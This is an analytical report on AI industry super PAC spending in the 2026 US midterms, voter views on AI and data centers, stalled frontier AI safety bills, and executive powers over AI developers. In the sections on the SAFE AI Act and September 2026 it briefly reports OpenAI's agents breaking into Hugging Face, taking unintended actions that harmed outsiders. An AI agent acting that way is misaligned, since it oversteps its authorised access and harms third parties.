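In the 2026 congressional elections, AI executives, investors and companies funded two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One network wanted light national rules for AI and the other wanted stronger ones. In November, most of the candidates the networks backed in close races lost. But nearly all of those candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so it is hard to tell how much the money or the AI issue mattered.

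### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The network wants Congress to override state AI laws with a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among its other biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

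Public First started some months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift can increase campaign spending, because a group that gets $20 million for educating the public can put more of its other money into campaigns.

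The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, denied opposing state laws as such. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said it would be natural for a comprehensive federal law to preempt state laws. So they mainly disagree about how strong a federal law must be before it displaces state laws, which the term "national framework" leaves open.

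The public also can't fully see who paid. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says violates federal disclosure rules.

### The crypto industry's example

Both networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few opponents and spent smaller amounts supporting many allies in both parties. Its most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins,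 digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending, though President Trump also supported it.

Reports on the 2026 elections often add crypto and AI money together, which makes AI spending look much larger than it was. The two industries' super PACs spent roughly $250 million, and about $170 million of that came from crypto groups. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The day after the election, White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reported that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side of competitive races. But most of that, $64 million, was crypto money spent on a single race in Ohio, where Brown ran again and won.

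### The fight over Alex Bores

The AI networks' biggest battle was for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary, and the district is so safely Democratic that the winner was almost sure to enter Congress. Leading the Future accepted the final RAISE Act but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version.

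By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42% of their primary spending. Other AI groups brought the total to about $27 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the split at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote.

The balance of AI money does not explain Bores's loss, since his AI backers spent more than twice as much as his AI opponents. But he lost by only a few thousand votes, and Leading the Future's $8 million of attacks could easily have moved that many.

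Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks helped Bores. Calvin told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly carried him into Congress. This is plausible, since the attacks made a little-known legislator famous. But $19 million of spending in his support did too, and nobody can separate the two effects.

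The best explanation may be that Lasher was expected to win and the outside spending roughly canceled out. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, contributed $10 million in support of Lasher. With that added to the AI money against Bores, the two sides had about $18 million and $19 million.

Lasher, like Bores, supported regulating AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If Leading the Future wanted a member of Congress who would leave AI alone, its spending failed.

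Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI election spending is partly a signal to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning them not to regulate AI without the industry's input and Public First promising to help those who did. Bores himself complained before the vote that the attacks would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Afterwards he said that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, and it could have had both effects.

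AI money had a better chance of changing the result in smaller primaries, where voters know little about the candidates and a few hundred thousand dollars buys a large share of the advertising. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won his nomination. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes at the end of election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She would have lost if about 600 of her voters had chosen her rival, so the money may well have changed the result.

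### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

The table covers the close races where White found AI money and identified a winner by 4 November. It excludes crypto money but includes some AI money from the primaries.

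| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), from You Can Push Back; $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (Democrat) |
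| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), from Public First | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Ricketts |
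| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (Democrat) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Adam Hamilton (Democrat) |

The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, funded the super PAC You Can Push Back mainly to promote AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance also wants stronger rules, while Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad promoting AI and warning against Democrats who would regulate it. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million.

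About $7.6 million of the $10.1 million in the table went to the losing side. Leading the Future lost both of its races, and every group on a winning side favored more regulation. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

But the candidates' party explains these results better than their AI donors do. Democrats beat Republicans in every race except Nebraska, eight of the nine. The groups that favored regulation won when they opposed a Republican, in Colorado and North Carolina, and Public First lost when it backed one in Alabama.

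There are signs that AI money could hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and one ad attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why a high win rate can mean little

Leading the Future had a much better record in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates it had backed, 25 had won by early July, a 96% win rate in decided races. Only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of those candidates except Bores had won.

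These win rates depend mostly on which candidates a group chooses to back. Suppose a super PAC backs 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, and 10 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect to win about 93 of the 100 races if its money has no effect, and about 96 if its money raises the chance of winning each close race from 50% to 80%. A win rate in the nineties is therefore almost no evidence of whether the money works.

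Fairshake's record in 2026 is a real example. One industry newsletter reported that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White, whose count differs slightly, separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Fairshake's candidate was | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| In a competitive race | 10 of 18 | 56% |

Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it on candidates who lost. The overall win rate doesn't show this because it counts a small contribution to a candidate who was sure to win the same as $64 million spent in Ohio.

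Spending on safe seats can still be worthwhile for a donor. A representative who is certain to win may be grateful for $200,000 anyway, and will be in Congress when a bill comes up. Such spending is closer to lobbying than to campaigning, and we should judge it by how the representative later votes.

### Did voters care about survival, or about data centers and jobs?

Most Americans thought that AI was moving too fast, and in an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said that its risks outweighed its benefits. GZERO Media cites a poll in which similar shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

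Support for rules also looks strong. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But the question combined two subjects, so someone who cared only about jobs would have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction. The question also mentioned no drawbacks, which made it easy to call a plan important.

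AI matters much less to voters when they have to rank it against other issues. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th, although it had gained importance faster than any other. Lack of awareness does not explain the low ranking. In a June survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), 48% had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. The sample was not random, so these figures are approximate.

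After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that 1% of people in his firm's polling named AI as what had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. Yet data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both findings can be true because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason.

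Opposition to data centers was widespread, rising from 49% to 61% in Annenberg polls during the year, PBS News reported. On election day, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the local environment. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

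This does not show that the data center issue decided those elections. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed one, and they voted predominantly Republican.

Campaign ads suggest which arguments professionals thought would work. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates, these ads cost $60 million, not much less than AI super PACs spent on all their congressional races. Most of the ads linked the companies and their data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Fewer warned about AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that Democrats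 have "potentially found a winning message" needs some caution.

Some of the anger at data centers may have come from fear of AI itself. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters felt the world was spinning faster and escaping their control, and that young union members in Michigan feared for their careers. The AI researcher David Krueger argued in a commentary for Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* (2026) page that voters wanted a pause on AI, not only on data centers. Some surely did, but most of the complaints that pollsters and campaigners reported were about bills, jobs and who would benefit, and few were about extinction.

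A new member of Congress could therefore satisfy much of this anger without doing anything about existential risk. Banning data centers near homes or making them pay for their own power would answer the most common complaints, and neither would require testing AI models. Still, when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Lawmakers who want a safety law can reasonably expect voters to like it, but they can't expect many to vote against colleagues who block it.

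### Influence on the people already in office

The raw results of the November elections can't show what AI money achieved, because voters were turning against Republicans everywhere. In a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, young people were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to back Trump in 2024, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Measuring the money's effect would require comparing Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who did not. Even that comparison could mislead, because the groups chose whom to support, and a group may rush money to a candidate who is already in trouble.

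Election results are an even worse guide to how spending affects sitting lawmakers. Suppose a representative believes that sponsoring an AI safety bill brings a 10% chance of a multimillion-dollar attack, and that such an attack would cut the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower the overall chance of re-election by one percentage point. That is a small drop, but a cautious representative might still decide not to sponsor the bill if doing so would win no voters. The super PAC would have achieved its aim without spending anything, and nobody outside the representative's office would know.

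The 2026 elections probably reduced this fear. Bores nearly won, and the man who beat him wanted similar laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate in June. White argues that Fairshake's losses have also weakened its hold over Congress, because that hold depends on lawmakers being afraid of it. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, more than twice what it spent against Bores, and its donors could easily give more.

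The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, argues in its September 2026 study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The November results weaken the idea that such gifts reliably win competitive elections. They don't refute the claim about policy, because a donor whose candidate loses a Senate race in South Carolina can still get a hearing from the winners of 50 safe seats. But a large gift doesn't prove that the donor bought a law either, and the study's total includes money from donors who wanted opposite things from Congress.

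The center proposes fuller disclosure of donors and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates. Disclosure would help most against influence over sitting lawmakers, because voters could then compare a member's donors with the member's votes. The center's larger aim is to overturn the legal framework, including the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, that allows companies and billionaires to spend without limit. That would take a reversal by the Court or a constitutional amendment, because Congress can't do it with an ordinary statute.

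## Why has Congress passed no binding safety law for frontier AI?

If AI money mainly influences people who already hold office, its effect should show in how Congress handles safety bills. By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none that bound the developers of frontier models, although many had been proposed. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that there were dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the full draft of a House proposal called the SAFE AI Act followed in the first days of December.

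Neither was likely to pass that month. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so any not passed by 3 January 2027 would have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

### What the main proposals would require

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill was milder than the licensing system the same senators had proposed in 2023, because developers would have to submit their models for testing but would not need to pass. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue, or about $27 million a day, could easily pay the minimum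 fine. A year later the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill to preempt state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. The 269-page draft included the twice-yearly audits of leading developers and the three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Two more members from each party joined them.

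The draft soon had critics on both sides. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

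On 23 July the same six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to publish model cards (short documents about what a model can do and how the developer tested it), manage their risks under a written framework, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This version would still preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

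In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stronger state laws. She was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November. It promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah to set safeguards of its own. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the full draft with its two rivals. All three would create a regulator in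 the Commerce Department:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Government control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release of an advanced model | Federal safety standards, and power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
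| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues, who want strict regulation, consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so the draft covers the danger a misaligned model poses before release. Developers would be liable when a model took actions they did not intend and harmed outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. To address recursive self-improvement, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testing is now voluntary, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could also require a given amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

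The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of this would take effect only after 18 months because an agency needs time to write rules and hire evaluators. However, if the length of tasks that AI agents can handle alone keeps doubling every seven months, they will manage tasks about six times as long after those 18 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for stronger measures than any of these bills contain. Newsweek reports that he declared a national emergency over AI and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Neither proposal had come close to passing by early December. A ban on superintelligence would also need a legal test for something nobody has built yet, and by the time a model clearly met the test, it might be too late to enforce the ban.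 A limit on capability growth, like the one in the SAFE draft, is meant to apply earlier.

### September 2026

Congress came closest to a deal in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The warning was hard to dismiss as science fiction because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only a month before. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 10 September, senators from both parties hoped to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

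Three senators mattered most in the talks. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee and could schedule a markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota negotiated for the Democrats. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, controlled which bills reached the Senate floor.

Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. The duty would have applied throughout development and could have supported a penalty for carelessness. The government could have blocked a model that seemed too dangerous to release, even if its developer had not been careless. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported on 14 September.

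The following day Hawley and Blumenthal pushed for a vote on their own bill. President Trump still opposed regulation and Congress was far from a consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The negotiators had no bipartisan bill by the end of the week they had aimed for.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that", Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as blaming the delay on a lack of bipartisan agreement about the text.

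The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a smaller bill. It would have created a safety board with access to new models 45 days before their release. Cruz objected. Trump also signed the White House accord that day, which gave senators who preferred voluntary promises an agreement to cite.

The talks had not resumed in the lame-duck session by early December. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills, and the Cruz–Klobuchar text was not among them.

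### Which explanations fit

Cruz's objection only stopped Warner's bill from passing by unanimous consent. Thune could still have given the bill floor time, though its supporters would then have needed 60 votes to end debate. None of the main bills got far enough in 2026 to face a filibuster or a veto. The 60-vote rule probably had more effect before bills reached the floor, because Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate, so either party could hold out for the terms it wanted.

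Trump's opposition explains the behavior of Republican leaders fairly well. They controlled both chambers in 2026 and had little reason to spend time on a bill that a president of their own party disliked and might veto. His opposition can't explain why Congress also passed no safety law in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, who had ordered developers to report their safety tests. The two periods are only roughly comparable, though, because Republicans already controlled the House and far fewer people were worried about AI then.

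There is better evidence for the fight over preemption as an explanation, because a bill's supporters changed when its position on preemption did. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors when it would have overridden state laws. After Trahan dropped that provision, Obernolte stayed off the bill. She made other changes at the same time, which may have been his reason, and Maloy's support for SAFE shows that some Republicans can accept a federal floor. But Obernolte had earlier spent months unable to find a Democrat who would accept preemption. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Cruz had also long wanted federal rules to replace what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws.

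The two parties could in principle make a deal that gives Republicans a single national standard and Democrats a strict one, but Democrats could reasonably doubt that they would get their side of it. A law can cancel state rules on the day it takes effect, while the protection it offers in return depends on an agency that has yet to write its rules and answers to a president who dislikes them. Democrats who expected to win in November also had a reason to wait for better terms, and Republicans had a reason to hurry, which may be part of why Cruz was frustrated.

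Rivalry between committees seems less important. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees and then went no further, so committees were not the only obstacle. In the Senate, the talks failed even though both the committee chair and the majority leader took part. AI does fall under several committees, however. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the testing to the Energy Department, while the later bills would give it to Commerce. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that Obernolte and Trahan sat on the House committee with the best claim to the subject but had no leadership role there.

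Lawmakers also sincerely disagree. Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026) found them "all over the map" on AI in September, even within their own parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats in June as split between working with Republicans on a compromise and holding out for sweeping rules. They disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Similarly, the sponsors of the three December bills all want the government to be able to block dangerous models but disagree about who should test them. The Senate negotiators also included a blocking power in their draft, so they very likely believed the danger was real. Doubt about the risk probably mattered more among the members who stayed out of the talks.

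### Where lobbying left a trace

Anthropic made the best-documented attempt by a company to write a federal safety law. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

Both texts relied on outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for their work or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

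To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noted that the draft did not require the court to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

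Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Hashim also found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates research. But it is hard to see a safety reason for telling judges to count only the harm from blocking a model. The draft also weakens the case that Anthropic's public calls for costly rules show its sincerity, because the company was privately asking lawmakers for milder rules. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

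There is good evidence that a company tried to weaken a federal law, but not that it succeeded. All three bills under consideration in December left stronger state laws in place, and two of them went well beyond the July bill.

A second possible trace is the definition of catastrophic risk in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It matches the definition in California's SB 53 almost exactly, including the thresholds for casualties and damage. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but House staff could easily have copied the definition without any company asking them to, since it was already law in the largest state.

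Votes provide even less evidence, because none of the main frontier bills had received a floor vote in either chamber. In the closest case, the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, defeating the companies that had lobbied for it.

Lobbying may still have helped to keep bills off the floor. Leaders don't have to explain why they leave a bill off the schedule, and a call from a donor wouldn't show in its text. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but popular proposals often fail in Congress, so the poll can't settle whether lobbying held the bills back. Companies have also lobbied for preemption, so their lobbying may have caused some of what looks like a dispute about states' rights. To show that, someone would need the letters, drafts and meeting records from before lawmakers settled on their positions.

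The new Congress will help to separate these explanations, because the election changed who sets the agenda but left the president, the filibuster and the companies in place:

| Explanation | What would support it from 2027 |
|---|---|
| Senate procedure | A safety bill wins a majority in the Senate but falls short of 60 votes. |
| Presidential opposition | Republicans who resisted a bill vote for it once Trump endorses it, or Trump vetoes one that passed. |
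| Preemption | Support rises or falls with the clause on state laws while the other clauses stay the same. |
| Committee rivalry | Bills stall while chairs argue over territory, and move once one panel takes charge. |
| Disagreement about the risk | Members change their positions after new evidence or incidents, whoever funds their campaigns. |
| Lobbying | A clause changes to match a company's private request, or members with AI donors act differently from similar members without them. |

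Several of these explanations could be true at once. Based on the evidence from 2026, presidential opposition and preemption did the most to stop a law. How much the industry contributed to either is unknown.

### Plans for January 2027

From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills get hearings and floor time, which removes one obstacle. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. If they did and all voted together, they would still need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto. An override would also take 290 votes in the House.

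That many Republicans won't be easy to find, but Maloy has backed the strictest of the three December bills, and Representative Nathaniel Moran has argued that his fellow Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Democrats could also attach a safety law to the annual defense bill, so that Trump would have to veto military spending to stop it. They would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and attaching a safety law that few Republicans can support would put the defense money at risk too.

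Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" in his letter of 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that they consider banning recursive self-improvement. Within days, one candidate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen's rival, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, had left AI legislation to the committees in his 2024 road map.

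Hickenlooper suggested a new select committee made up only of senators. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one on 29 September, saying that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen prefers a new joint committee with members from both chambers, which could help the House and Senate agree on a text.

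Either panel could hire technical staff and develop expertise independent of the companies. But select and joint committees usually can't send bills to the floor, and Hickenlooper described his as a complement to existing committees. If the new panel had no power over legislation, it would add hearings while existing committees kept their jurisdiction over AI, and those committees might wait for its findings before acting. Van Hollen would avoid some of these problems by moving bipartisan bills at the same time.

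The House also has a new bipartisan caucus on AI, an informal group of members that can't issue subpoenas or approve bills. It can still help a Republican who wants to support a safety law but doesn't want to be the only one.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often votes against his own party, doubts that Congress will act against the companies that fund its members. It sometimes does, as the 99–1 vote shows, at least when the alternative is to take power away from the states. Imposing costly duties on those companies would be harder. If Democratic leaders bring SAFE or MONITOR to the floor, voters will be able to compare members' votes with their donors. If the bills never get a floor vote, Massie may be right, but it will be much harder to tell whether money was the reason.

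## What did the executive branch show it could do in 2026?

The Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market in one evening, while Congress was debating bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Officials relied on a 2018 export statute that does not mention frontier AI.

### Powers a president already has

A president can't create a licensing system for AI by decree. But Congress has given the executive branch several older powers over companies and technology, and officials can use them against an AI developer:

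| Power | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Officials can require a license before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners, and prosecute a company that shares it without one. | They do not cover use by Americans, and may not cover use over the internet. |
| Defense Production Act | Officials can put government orders first, demand information from companies, and approve agreements between competitors, which then have a defense against antitrust suits. | It contains no clear power to forbid a release, and most of it lapses unless Congress renews it. |
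| Procurement | Agencies can set conditions for the AI they buy. | A company can give up the government's business. |
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon can shut a supplier out of defense work. | The supplier can sell to everyone else, and can sue. |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or inviting public comment. Because AI companies employ many foreign engineers, such a letter can disrupt their research as well as their sales.

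It is less clear that the law covers the way people use AI. Customers normally reach a model over the internet while it stays on the developer's computers, and export control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control such remote access. A license requirement also cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

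The other powers are weaker tools for stopping a release. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests, but this did not require them to delay a release, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Procurement affects only companies that want to sell to the government. Trump has used it to demand that federal agencies avoid "woke" AI.

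Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defense contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Congress authorized such designations to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The dispute was still before two federal courts in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was extraordinarily good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit.

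### The June order

Until then, the administration had mostly tried to reduce regulation of the industry. In December 2025, Trump had signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). After Mythos changed the discussion, the administration announced on 5 May that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to the consulting firm EY. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a version on 2 June (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

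The text of Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
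3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Section 3(c) provides that none of this authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

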